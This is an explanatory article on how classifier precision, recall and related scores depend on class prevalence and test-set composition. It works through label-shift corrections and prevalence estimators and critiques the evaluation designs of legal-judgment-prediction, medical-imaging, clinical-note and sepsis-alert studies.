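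Hand-picked cases usually don't meet this condition. If the firm fills the non-privileged half of its test set with newsletters and delivery notices, B might wrongly flag 0.05% of them instead of 0.2%. Its calculated precision at 1% prevalence would then be 92%, when the true figure is 75%. Taking the privileged e-mails from an old lawsuit and the others from the current client would also break the condition, and the error could go in either direction.

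Sometimes the condition fails even when the evaluator samples carefully. Lipton and colleagues consider it reasonable where the class causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. An outbreak of pneumonia produces more patients with pneumonia, but their X-rays may look much the same as before. In weather forecasting, the features cause the class. Today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain, so *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* calls the idea of label shift "incoherent" there. The condition can also fail when something unobserved affects both the class and the features. For example, cancer may be both more common and more advanced at a specialist hospital than at a general one. Advanced cancer is easier to detect, so recall would rise along with prevalence.

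Evaluators can partly check the condition without labelling new cases. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the labelled cases to the estimated deployment shares and comparing their features with those of unlabelled cases from deployment. A difference larger than sampling error is evidence against label shift. The comparison has to use features or scores rather than yes-or-no flags alone. With two classes, every flag rate between F and R corresponds to some prevalence, so the flag rates would match whether or not the condition held.

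### Two conversions on real data

Conversion clearly worked for the detector of economic announcements studied by Huang and colleagues. The calculated precision in the inflation pool was 17.7%, and the measured precision was 18.3%. The calculation used recall from the inflation pool, but a true forecast, using only the jobs pool, would have been nearly as accurate. In the jobs pool, the detector found 111 of 164 announcements and raised false alarms in 11 of the other 36 windows. At the inflation pool's prevalence of 10.5%, those rates give a precision of 20.6%.

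With only 36 windows, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate gives a forecast precision anywhere from 14% to 31%. Every value in that range is still much closer to the true precision than the old figure of 95.5%. The conversion worked because the false-positive rate was similar in the two pools, at 31% and 35%. Most of the false alarms came from a programming mistake that would affect any pool. The detector compared two-minute price moves with a threshold based on one-second moves, so about a third of ordinary windows passed a threshold that was meant to be strict.

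The conversion was only partly successful in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*. Jev's precision was 88.5% on the benchmark and 71.7% on the second set of files, where the conversion gave 77.9%. Converting the benchmark figure therefore removed about 60% of the error that would have come from using it unchanged. The remaining error was due to a higher false-positive rate on the second set, which more than offset a rise in recall from 72.5% to 81.8%.

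A change in the kinds of cases within each class probably explains part of this. The "positive" class combines 19 kinds of questionable setting. Three kinds that Jev detected almost perfectly made up 122 of the 275 positives in the second set, which would help to explain the higher recall. Measuring error rates for each kind separately and reweighting them would have corrected for a different mix of kinds, but not for differences between the files themselves. The choice of rates also matters at lower prevalences. At 10%, the benchmark's rates give a precision of about 46%, and the second set's give 38%.

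### When nobody knows the proportions

When the prevalence is unknown, the simplest approach is to report scores over a plausible range. If the firm expects between 0.5% and 5% of a new client's e-mails to be privileged, A's precision will be between 8% and 49% and B's between 60% and 94%. B's lowest precision is higher than A's highest, so a more exact estimate of prevalence would not change which classifier is more precise, but it would help the firm plan how many lawyers to assign.

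*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends estimating the deployment prevalence first, before recalibrating the model or choosing a threshold. The most direct method is to label a random sample of the new cases, but when labels are expensive, the prevalence can be estimated from the classifier's output.

The share of cases that a classifier flags, q, is not the prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. But q = πR + (1 − π)F, and solving for π gives

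π = (q − F) / (R − F).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, to estimate the share of those answers that are correct.

If A flags 5.85% of a client's e-mails, the formula gives a prevalence of (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 1%. If A's false-positive rate is really 5.5% instead of 5%, the estimate drops to 0.4%, and A's precision drops from 15% to 6%. The estimate is this sensitive to the error because most of A's flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts one number from another that is barely larger. B is much better suited to estimating prevalence. At 1% prevalence it flags about 0.8% of e-mails, and raising its false-positive rate by a tenth, from 0.2% to 0.22%,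 lowers the estimate only to 0.97%.

The formula can also fail completely when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. In one batch, it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With q at zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero or less, whatever the recall. The study also warns against mixing units. The model's recall of about 20% was for patterns of defects, but it reported flags for individual turns of a conversation, so the formula needs recall per turn.

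Correcting a score with error rates measured on other data is also risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines language models that grade two other models' answers to exam questions. The variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(R − F)², so the estimate is very unstable when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In biology, one judge's R − F was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct both scores can then rank the wrong model first, and one such comparison on the biology questions did so with high confidence.

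### Estimating many shares at once

Lipton and colleagues extend the flag-rate formula to any number of classes. At the hotel company, the software would put 12.7% of e-mails in tax, 19.3% in accounting and 68% in catering. Each figure is the sum of the three unknown shares, each multiplied by a known confusion rate. Solving the resulting three equations recovers the true shares of 10%, 20% and 70%.

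The equations have no unique solution if the software can't tell two subjects apart, or if it never predicts one of them, which can easily happen with a rare class. Sampling error can also make the estimated share of a rare class negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero when they use the estimates to retrain a classifier. They suggest merging classes that the software can't separate, or using its predicted probabilities instead of its final choices.

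Saerens and colleagues use the probabilities from the start. Their method takes the class shares in the training data as its first estimate, adjusts each new case's probability to those shares, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate. It repeats the last two steps until the estimate settles. Suppose a model trained on balanced data gives 18 of 100 e-mails a 90% probability of being privileged and the other 82 a 10% probability. The estimated prevalence starts at 50%, moves to 24%, 16%, 13% and 12%, and settles at 10%. The method is an instance of the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general way of estimating quantities when some of the data are missing, in this case the labels.

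In a simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on classes of equal size and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases. When the true share of a class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion-matrix method 18.1%. When the true share was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The confusion-matrix method's errors were probably larger in part because the researchers measured the confusion rates on the training data, where a network makes fewer mistakes than on new cases. If those rates had been close to perfect, the method would have returned roughly the share of cases the network assigned to the class. A network that is right 90% of the time on each class would assign 18% of cases to a class whose true share is 10%.

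*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* cites later work in which EM clearly beat the confusion-matrix methods once the model's probabilities had been calibrated. It also reports that its own method beats EM in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images. These tests provide little evidence of how the methods would perform on legal or medical records.

All these methods treat changes in the output as the result of changes in the class shares. If A's flag rate rises from 5.85% to 6.35%, the formula gives an increase in prevalence from 1% to 1.6%. But the same rise would occur if prevalence stayed at 1% and the false-positive rate went up to 5.5%, perhaps because the client had started sending a new kind of newsletter. The firm should respond differently in the two cases, and it needs some newly labelled e-mails to tell them apart.

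Prati and de Faria propose monitoring each class's error rate separately as labels arrive. On simulated data and four real data sets, an alarm based on these rates raised no excess false alarms when only the class shares changed, unlike alarms based on the overall error rate. But labels often arrive late. A bank, for example, may need weeks to confirm that a payment was fraudulent. While labels are missing, Prati and de Faria use the model's calibrated probabilities in their place. This recovered recall in some of the real settings but only partly corrected precision.

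## How do legal benchmarks compose their test sets?

Converting a score to different class proportions requires error rates for each class and test cases that resemble those the classifier will be used on. Legal benchmarks often lack one or the other. Their makers usually select test cases from an archive of decided cases, and both the archive and the selection affect which cases the score represents.

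### Half, two thirds or nine tenths violations

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have breached the European Convention on Human Rights. For a decade, researchers have trained classifiers to label cases "violation" or "non-violation" based on the facts. The researchers all take their cases from the Court's public database, yet the share of violations in their test data ranges from 50% to about 90%.

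Aletras and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2016, using 584 cases, half of them violations. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, gives their accuracy as 79%. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions*, doubted that the cases were representative of the Court's work. Only 80 concerned Article 6, the right to a fair trial, although most of the Court's judgments involve that article. O'Sullivan and Beel also criticised a later study that balanced its training data and tested on the remaining cases. For each article, the remaining cases all belonged to the more common class, so a classifier that always predicted that class would have scored 100%.

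O'Sullivan and Beel argued that a test set should have the class shares a user can expect in future, and they took past shares as the best guide. They built a separate test set for each of twelve articles, with 1,456 cases in total, 87% of them violations. Their models averaged 68.8% accuracy, while always predicting the more common past outcome for each article scored 86.7%.

That comparison is fair for a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, but it partly reflects how O'Sullivan and Beel trained the models. They used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the models learned to treat both outcomes as equally likely in advance. If such a model is otherwise calibrated, it should answer "non-violation" in use only when it puts the probability of a violation below about 13%, rather than below 50%. Most of the errors were missed violations, as expected when the threshold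 is too high. A lower threshold might have let the models match the simple rule. A balanced test set would have hidden this problem, because the simple rule would have scored only 50% on it.

In *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019) balanced the training data so that the models would not favour one outcome, but left the test set unbalanced. The test set contains 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018. Violations make up 66% of these cases, which the researchers say is approximately their share in the database. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.40 for a classifier that always chose the majority class.

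### What counts as a non-violation

Chalkidis and colleagues reported a macro-averaged precision of 90.4% and a macro-averaged recall of 79.3% for their best model. The test set contained 1,974 violations and 1,024 non-violations, so these figures imply that the model found about 99.5% of the violations but recognised only about 59% of the non-violations.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that most of those non-violations were inadmissible cases. The Court declares an application inadmissible if it does not meet certain conditions, for example if the applicant has not first tried the national courts. The Court then never decides whether there was a violation.

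| Cases labelled "non-violation" | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| The Court found no violation | 652 | 382 |
| The Court declared all or part of the case inadmissible | 2,636 | 636 |
| Other wrong labels | 261 | 6 |
| Total | 3,549 | 1,024 |

Inadmissible cases make up 62% of the non-violations in the test set, close to the 59% of non-violations that the model recognised. A program that spotted inadmissible cases perfectly and answered "violation" to everything else would have a macro-F1 of 0.84, slightly better than the published 0.82, without distinguishing any real non-violation from a violation. The published scores don't show whether the model worked like this. To find out, its recall would have to be measured separately for inadmissible cases and for real non-violations.

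Namazov and colleagues treat the inadmissible cases as labelling errors, but whether they are errors depends on what the user wants to know. A scholar studying how the Court interprets a right should leave them out, since the Court said nothing about the right in those cases. For an applicant who wants to know whether the Court will find in their favour, an inadmissible case is a loss, as is a finding of no violation.

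Excluding the inadmissible and other mislabelled cases also raises the share of violations in the test set from 66% to 84%. This is close to the 87% in O'Sullivan and Beel's test sets, so much of the apparent disagreement about the "realistic" share comes from different definitions of the rarer class.

### Why two recent papers balance their test data

Namazov and colleagues built a new collection without the inadmissible cases. It has 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, so 91% are violations. For their experiments, they discarded cases with a violation until the classes were equal. They were studying how well different methods explain a classifier's answers, so they needed a classifier that had learned something about both outcomes, but they didn't need to estimate how often it would be right in practice.

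The classifier had an F1 of 0.77 on the balanced test set. If it classifies 77% of the cases in each class correctly, only about a quarter of its "non-violation" answers would be right on a test set with the same proportions as the full collection, where non-violations are rare.

Even this conversion is doubtful, because Namazov and colleagues matched violations to non-violations within each article instead of discarding violations purely at random. Their balanced set has 579 violations and 579 non-violations under Article 6, and 333 of each under Article 8, the right to private and family life. This matching stops the classifier from using the article as a clue to the outcome. But it also gives the remaining violations the same mix of articles as the non-violations, and that mix may differ from the mix among all violations. The classifier did better on Article 8 (0.83) than on Article 6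 (0.76), so the mix affects the overall score. It is therefore safer to convert the score separately for each article.

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, used the European Court of Human Rights cases in LexGLUE, a collection of legal benchmarks. This test set has 1,000 cases, 89.8% of them violations. Saka tested two language models on a balanced sample of 200, explaining that accuracy and calibration are hard to interpret when the classes are very uneven. The sample keeps 100 of the 102 non-violations, so it loses almost no information about the rare class. It also saves money because it takes a fifth as many model runs as the full set.

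A simple word-frequency baseline ranked cases about equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.837 on the balanced sample and 0.834 on the full set. The Brier score, where lower is better, did depend on the class proportions. Both language models scored about 0.20 on the balanced sample, better than the 0.25 from giving every case a probability of 50%. On the full set, the word-frequency baseline scored 0.111, worse than the 0.092 from giving every case a probability of 89.8%. Saka did not run the language models on the full set, so it is unknown whether they would have beaten that constant guess.

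The balanced sample also makes one of Saka's findings hard to interpret. Saka tested a pipeline that scores each paragraph of a case and combines the scores, partly with Bayes' rule, starting from an 89.8% chance of a violation. Calibration error rose from about 0.16 for one of the language models alone to 0.46 for the pipeline. Saka attributes the increase to a mismatch between the starting probability and the sample. But 89.8% is correct for the full test set, and the mismatch exists only because Saka balanced the sample. The method also did poorly on the full set, where combining the word-frequency scores with Bayes' rule gave a Brier score of 0.222, twice that of averaging them. So the pipeline is probably badly calibrated at the natural proportions too, but the 0.46 doesn't measure how badly.

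### Can balancing explain a fall of 29 points?

Carvalho Neto (2026) makes a stronger claim for balanced test sets in *LegalBench-BR*. The benchmark tests whether a model can sort appeals from a Brazilian state court into civil, consumer, tax, administrative and criminal law. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model, correctly classified 94.5% of the original test set, where 78% of the cases were civil, but 65.7% of a balanced set with 21 cases per area. Carvalho Neto attributes the whole difference to the fact that answering "civil" when in doubt no longer worked as a shortcut.

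The benchmark's figures rule this out. Haiku recognised 17 of the 21 civil cases in the balanced set, a recall of 81%. Civil cases make up 78% of the original set, so with the same recall they would contribute about 63 percentage points of accuracy. The other four areas would add 22 points if Haiku got every case right, so its accuracy on the original set could not exceed about 85%.

In fact, Haiku was right on only 52 of the 84 other cases in the balanced set, or 62%. If those four areas make up equal parts of the remaining 22%, the expected accuracy on the original set is

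0.78 × 81% + 0.22 × 62% ≈ 77%.

The change in proportions would then account for about 11 of the 29 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the rest, because the upper end of the 95% interval for civil recall is 92%, and even with that recall and no mistakes in any other area, accuracy would be only 94%.

So the two test sets must differ in their cases, their labels or the way Carvalho Neto ran the model. The cases probably differ. Carvalho Neto first collected 2,000 proceedings, 97% of them from commercial law chambers, then searched by chamber and for terms such as "habeas corpus" to find more cases in the other areas. Civil cases make up 78% of the original test set but only 52% of the final collection, which suggests that the original test set came from an earlier stage of collection.

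The labels are a bigger concern, because Haiku drafted them. It classified every proceeding, and Carvalho Neto discarded the 15.6% on which it reported low confidence. Fixed rules, such as assigning everything from a criminal chamber to criminal law, then changed 6.3% of the remaining labels. Because the other 93.7% were still Haiku's original labels, its 94.5% accuracy on the original test set may largely reflect consistency with its own earlier output. Its lower accuracy on the balanced set may be partly due to the prompt, since the labelling prompt required a confidence score and a reason, while the test prompt required a single word.

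Carvalho Neto also concludes that BERTimbau, a small Portuguese model, is much better than Haiku after further training on this task. BERTimbau got 92 of the 105 balanced cases right, compared with Haiku's 69. But BERTimbau's F1 on civil cases was only 0.72, which, combined with its 92 correct answers, implies that it recognised 13, 14 or 17 of the 21 civil cases. The table shows its expected accuracy for other proportions of civil cases, again with the remaining areas equal in size.

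| Civil share | Haiku | BERTimbau, if it recognised 13 civil cases | BERTimbau, if it recognised 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (balanced) | 66% | 88% | 88% |
| 52% (final collection) | 72% | 77% | 85% |
| 78% (original test set) | 77% | 69% | 83% |

BERTimbau is ahead in either case at 52%, but at 78% the published figures are not enough to tell which model is more accurate. BERTimbau may also have an unfair advantage, as Carvalho Neto acknowledges, because it can learn to rely on the names of court chambers, which the labelling rules also used.

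The balanced set revealed a serious weakness in administrative law. Haiku's F1 there was 0.08, which corresponds to about one correct answer in 21 cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got none right. When administrative cases make up 5.5% of a test set, missing nearly all of them lowers accuracy by only about five points. Reporting recall by area would have shown the same weakness on any test set with enough administrative cases.

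### Rare articles and rare charges

Separating violations from non-violations is a two-class problem, but many legal tasks have a long tail of rare labels. Chalkidis and colleagues also tested models on predicting which of 66 articles and protocols a state had violated. Of these 66 labels, 45 never occur in the training data and another 11 occur in fewer than 50 cases. The best model had a micro-F1 of 60.0 out of 100 over all labels and 60.8 over the frequent ones, so the rare labels barely affected the overall score. On the 11 rare labels alone, its micro-F1 was 8.9, with a recall of 5%.

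In another task, the models predicted each case's importance on the Court's four-point scale. More than half of the cases have the lowest rating. Always predicting that rating gave a smaller average error (0.369) than the best model (0.437), although it cannot identify any landmark cases. Chalkidis and colleagues kept the test set unchanged and added a second measure, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. It was 0.527 for the best model and undefined for the constant prediction.

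Some researchers remove the tail instead. Chalkidis and colleagues mention a study of Chinese criminal cases that dropped every charge with fewer than 80 cases, and object that real courts have to decide rare cases too. Models handle some charges badly even in large collections of Chinese cases. Zambrano's review includes a 2018 method that predicts the charge with 94.9% accuracy but an F1 of 49.1. A gap that large is possible only if the F1 is an unweighted average over charges and the method does poorly on many of the rare ones.

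*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan et al., 2026) handles the long tail of rare charges by sampling its test cases evenly across charges, "to reduce charge-frequency bias". The test set has 1,000 cases with one defendant and 2,000 with several, covering 201 charges. The paper's system predicted the charge with 79.4% accuracy on the single-defendant cases. Because of the even sampling, this figure measures how well the system covers the criminal code and can't be read as its accuracy on a court's ordinary caseload, where some charges are much more common than others.

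TopJudge, an earlier method, had an accuracy of 71.8% on the same balanced cases. According to Zambrano's review, the 2018 paper that introduced it reported 85.7% on cases from the same national collection. The two tests may also have used different training data and different lists of charges, so balancing may not explain the whole difference.

With fewer than ten single-defendant cases per charge on average, the set provides little evidence about performance on any individual charge. It may not be exactly balanced either. If every case has one charge and all charges are equally common, a classifier with accuracy a must have a macro-F1 of at least 2a²/(1 + a). The language model Hunyuan-A13B had 67.1% accuracy, so its macro-F1 should be at least 53.9%, but Yang and colleagues report 42.9%. Either the cases do not meet those conditions, or the average includes charges that the model predicted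 but the test set does not contain. A published count of cases per charge would help settle this.

Zambrano's own study keeps the natural imbalance in its data. It predicts where French appeal courts will decide a child should live after the parents separate. Of 18,937 rulings, 67.3% place the child with the mother, 22.3% with the father and 10.5% with each parent in turn. Zambrano had already removed a tail of 966 rulings with other outcomes because they did not fit these three classes.

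Among the thirteen judges with the most rulings, the share that went to the mother ranges from 58% to 75%, so always predicting "mother" would be up to 17 percentage points more accurate for one judge than for another. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of these judges and reports F1 scores of up to 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a model trained on rulings by many other judges. Readers need each judge's class shares to interpret these differences in F1.

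The test sets for individual judges are also small. Zambrano set aside 20% of the rulings for testing, or about 62 for the judge with the fewest rulings. Only about seven of those would be shared arrangements. Siblings get separate rulings, so the 62 rulings would come from about 35 families, and rulings on siblings probably tend to agree.

### Cases that never reach the archive

A test set that matches its archive can still have the wrong proportions for the people who will use the classifier. Namazov and colleagues put the share of inadmissible applications to the European Court of Human Rights at around 90%. At that rate, at most about 100 of every 1,000 applications lead to a decision on whether there was a violation. If the Court finds a violation in 91% of those, as in their collection, about 91 of the 1,000 applicants succeed. The real number would be lower, because the Court also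 strikes out some applications, for example when the applicant withdraws or the parties have resolved the issue.

The Court finds a violation in about 91% of the cases it decides on the merits but in no more than about 9% of applications, so always answering "violation" would be accurate for the decided cases and very inaccurate for applications. A lawyer advising someone on whether to apply needs a classifier that works on applications. Its performance on them can't be calculated from a test set of cases decided on the merits, because that set has no inadmissible cases on which to measure error rates.

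The US Supreme Court selects its cases even more deliberately. Zambrano notes that always predicting a win for the party that brought the appeal would be right nearly 68% of the time, because the Court mostly accepts cases with a plausible reason to overturn the lower court. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, report an accuracy of 70% for two well-known systems that predict the Court's decisions. That is a small improvement on the simple rule, and it doesn't measure how the systems would perform on the many appeals the Court refused to hear.

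*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests language models on a more heavily selected test set. Before relying on an earlier judgment, a lawyer in a common-law country has to check whether later courts have overruled, criticised or limited it. Commercial services flag such negative treatment, and the test set was built from 239 citations that these services had already flagged as negative. Only ten of the citations are neutral, and the services had flagged those by mistake.

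Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model on the broad categories, at 79.1%. Always choosing the most common category, which covers earlier judgments that the later court limited or distinguished from its own case, would score about 65%. Gemini correctly labelled five of the ten neutral citations and mislabelled about ten of the 229 negative ones as neutral. If every answer other than "neutral" counts as a warning, its recall is about 96% and its false-positive rate is 50%. In this test set, 98% of its warnings are correct. With the same recall and false-positive rate, only 9% would be correct if one citation in 20 were negative.

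Neither figure reliably indicates how the model would perform in ordinary use. With only ten neutral citations, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 24% to 76%, so the calculated precision could be from 6% to 17%. The ten are also unusually hard, since each had misled a professional service. Gemini would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday neutral citations, but the test set contains none. The test set can measure how well a model sorts citations that someone has already flagged, which is useful to an editor who reviews those flags, but it can't tell a lawyer how well the model would find negative treatment in a full list of citations.

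### Facts that the court wrote afterwards

A test on published judgments can be far too easy even with the right proportions. Most classifiers take as input the section of a judgment that sets out the facts. Medvedeva and McBride point out that this text doesn't exist until the court has made its decision. The two sides have usually disputed the facts by then, and the judges describe the ones that matter for their conclusion. A lawyer who wants a forecast has only an earlier and often one-sided account.

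Medvedeva and McBride cite an experiment on European Court of Human Rights cases in which a model had an F1 of 0.92 when it used the facts from final judgments. The same type of model had an F1 of 0.64 when it used the facts that the Court published soon after receiving the complaint. Reweighting the classes could not have predicted this drop, because the text within each class differs between the two sources.

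The wording of French judgments can reveal the outcome. According to Zambrano, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, introduces an appellant's argument with one formula when it rejects the appeal and a slightly different one when it overturns the lower court. Two studies of this court reported accuracies of 97.0% and 98.6%, and Zambrano suspects that their models learned to recognise such phrases.

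Medvedeva and McBride examined 171 papers on predicting judgments and found only 12 that clearly used information available before the decision. Among those 12, only one paper that trained on text had an accuracy above 70%. It reached 75% on summaries that the European Court of Human Rights publishes while a case is pending. A later study with similar but less data reached 65% to 68%, depending on the year.

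These summaries are also a selected sample, because the Court prepares them only for some of the applications it accepts. They suit an applicant who is considering a settlement in a case already under way, but they can't help someone decide whether to apply. Lower-court judgments are also available before the higher court decides, but the losing side does not always appeal, so the cases that reach the higher court are a selected sample too. Medvedeva and McBride therefore want developers to decide first who will use the system and at what stage. For a law firm, they suggest testing on the firm's written submissions for earlier hearings, together with the outcomes of those cases.

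## What do medical and security evaluations show at realistic proportions?

Hospitals and security teams process many cases, so researchers can sometimes count a classifier's false alarms at the class proportions found in real use. Their results confirm that precision depends heavily on how common a class is. They also show that recall and the false-positive rate change with the kinds of cases in each class, and adjusting the class proportions can't correct for that.

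### One set of orthopaedic notes, balanced and natural

Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, trained models to sort clinical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories: spinal, musculoskeletal, bone, hip, other and unknown. The balanced data have 1,000 notes per category in each language. The natural data have 134,979 notes in the proportions left after the researchers cleaned a hospital's records.

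The table gives averages over the three languages. IndicBERT-HPA is the researchers' own model, which adds components for Hindi and Punjabi to the existing IndicBERT model.

| Model | Macro-F1, balanced | Macro-F1, natural | Calibration error, balanced | Calibration error, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT-HPA | 0.818 | 0.879 | 0.112 | 0.077 |
| DistilBERT | 0.765 | 0.678 | 0.035 | 0.097 |
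| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.096 |
| IndicBERT | 0.594 | 0.724 | 0.003 | 0.082 |
| mDeBERTa | 0.368 | 0.746 | 0.008 | 0.085 |

IndicBERT-HPA has the highest macro-F1 on both the balanced and the natural data, but on the natural data DistilBERT drops from second place to last and mDeBERTa rises from last to third. Calibration changes even more. IndicBERT-HPA has the worst calibration error on the balanced data and the best on the natural data, mainly because the other four models' calibration gets much worse.

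Ali and colleagues trained each model separately for the two experiments, on about 12,600 notes for the balanced one and 94,500 for the natural one, so these changes should not be attributed to the test proportions. Uneven classes tend to lower the macro-F1 of an unchanged classifier, yet four of the five models scored higher on the natural data.

The "unknown" category shows how different the two versions of a model can be. On balanced English notes, IndicBERT-HPA had a recall of 85% and a precision of 70% for this category, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. At the natural prevalence of 2.4%, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 23%. The version trained on natural data had a precision of 89% and a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. The different mix of other categories could explain some of the drop in the false-positive rate, but not all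 of it.

Ali and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models without training them on either data set. An unchanged model's average recall doesn't depend on class shares, so it should be similar on both data sets. But DeepSeek's average recall on English notes was 26% on the balanced data and 69% on the natural data, and Zephyr's on Punjabi notes was 20% and 61%. Zephyr's scores on the balanced data are what a model would get by giving every note the same answer. The notes, the prompts or the processing of the answers must therefore have differed between the two tests.

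### A macro-F1 of 0.88 or 0.65

Ali and colleagues also report a much lower score for IndicBERT-HPA at natural proportions. To test a method for referring doubtful notes to a doctor, they drew 5,000 notes at random from the natural test data. Before any referrals, the model's macro-F1 on these notes was 0.65 and its accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 0.88 and 87.9% on the full test data.

Chance can't explain this gap. Accuracy on a random sample of 5,000 notes should be within about one percentage point of the full figure. An accuracy of 87.9% on the full test data, about 20,200 notes, means about 2,450 errors. The sample has about 1,425 errors, so a random quarter of the notes would have to contain 58% of all the errors. Even after the method referred 27.7% of the sample to a doctor, accuracy on the remaining notes was 84.4%, still below the 87.9% for the full test data with no referrals.

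Ali and colleagues warn against treating the sample's score as a replacement for the full result, but they don't explain why the two differ. The difference also matters for the ranking, because the sample's score of 0.65 is lower than every other model's full-test score in the table. Settling which model is best would require running the others on the same 5,000 notes.

The natural proportions may also partly reflect how someone assembled the data. Hip problems make up 54% of the English and Hindi notes but only 5% of the Punjabi ones, while spinal problems make up 3% of the English and Hindi notes and 56% of the Punjabi ones. Yet the English and Hindi data each have exactly 8,236 musculoskeletal notes, and the English and Punjabi data each have exactly 6,112 bone notes and 4,013 "other" notes. Separately written records would be very unlikely to match like this.

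### Head and tail findings in chest X-rays

An X-ray can show several abnormalities at once, so Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *Med-AR*, score each finding as its own yes-or-no problem and keep the natural proportions in the test data. They rank the findings in each data set by number of positive training images and divide them into three groups of roughly equal size. Here are the results of their larger model on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and reports, for which they used 110 findings:

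| Group | Positive training images per finding | Mean AUROC | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4,210 or more | 0.892 | 0.443 |
| Medium | 1,106 to 4,209 | 0.903 | 0.244 |
| Tail | fewer than 1,106 | 0.897 | 0.144 |

AUROC is almost the same in all three groups, while AUPRC in the tail is a third of its value in the head. This doesn't mean that the model is worse at recognising rare findings, because AUPRC also depends on prevalence. Random ranking would give an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is below 0.73% for every tail finding and at least 2.8% for every head finding. The tail score is therefore at least 20 times the chance level and the head score at most 16 times. Reviewers of the flagged images will still see more false alarms for rare findings, and AUPRC reflects that.

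The groups are useful for comparing models on one data set. On the MIMIC-CXR tail, the larger model has an AUPRC of 0.144, while a model that the researchers trained with an older method has 0.103. Comparing tails between data sets is much less informative. For PadChest, another public collection, Prabhu and colleagues used only the 29 most common of 174 findings, so the PadChest "tail" omits the rarest ones. A finding present in 1.5% of training images would be in the tail of PadChest but in the medium group of MIMIC-CXR. On PadChest, the model's AUPRC is higher for the tail (0.494) than for the head (0.458).

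Averages can also hide how little evidence there is for the rarest findings. Prabhu and colleagues kept MIMIC-CXR findings that appear in more than 0.02% of training images. At that prevalence, a finding would have about four positive examples in the test set of 21,466 images.

Their sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity figures need careful interpretation for a different reason. On the public data sets, they chose the threshold for each finding to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is the same as maximising balanced accuracy. For a finding in 0.5% of images, this treats one miss as equal to 199 false alarms, a trade-off few radiology departments would choose for every rare finding.

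### A sepsis alert in use

The clearest medical evidence comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but precision was low, staff would have received many alerts, and results varied widely between institutions.

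*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* shows how much precision depends on whether an evaluator counts each hospital stay or each prediction as a case. Both are possible because the model makes new predictions throughout a stay.

| One case is | AUROC | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| a hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | about 6 |
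| a single prediction | 0.62 | about 4% | about 24 |

Lower prevalence alone can't explain the second row, because AUROC doesn't depend on class proportions. Splitting a stay into separate predictions also changes the cases. The model has to distinguish the hours before sepsis from the many other hours in hospital, including hours when patients are very ill for other reasons. The figures for whole stays may help a hospital estimate how many patients the software will flag, but the second row is closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert will experience.

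### Do sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence?

Medical students usually learn that precision depends on prevalence and that sensitivity and specificity don't. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, tells readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as "inherently stable", although it also says that study design and population can make them vary with prevalence in practice.

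Sensitivity and specificity are guaranteed to stay the same as prevalence changes only under label shift, when the kinds of cases within each class don't change. In medicine they often do. Doctors define diabetes, for example, by a cut-off in blood sugar. In a population where diabetes is common, many of the people without it will have blood sugar just below the cut-off. A test is more likely to mistake them for people with diabetes, so its specificity falls.

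*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes such differences as widespread and sometimes large enough to affect treatment. It cites a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which showed a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled analysis, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence.

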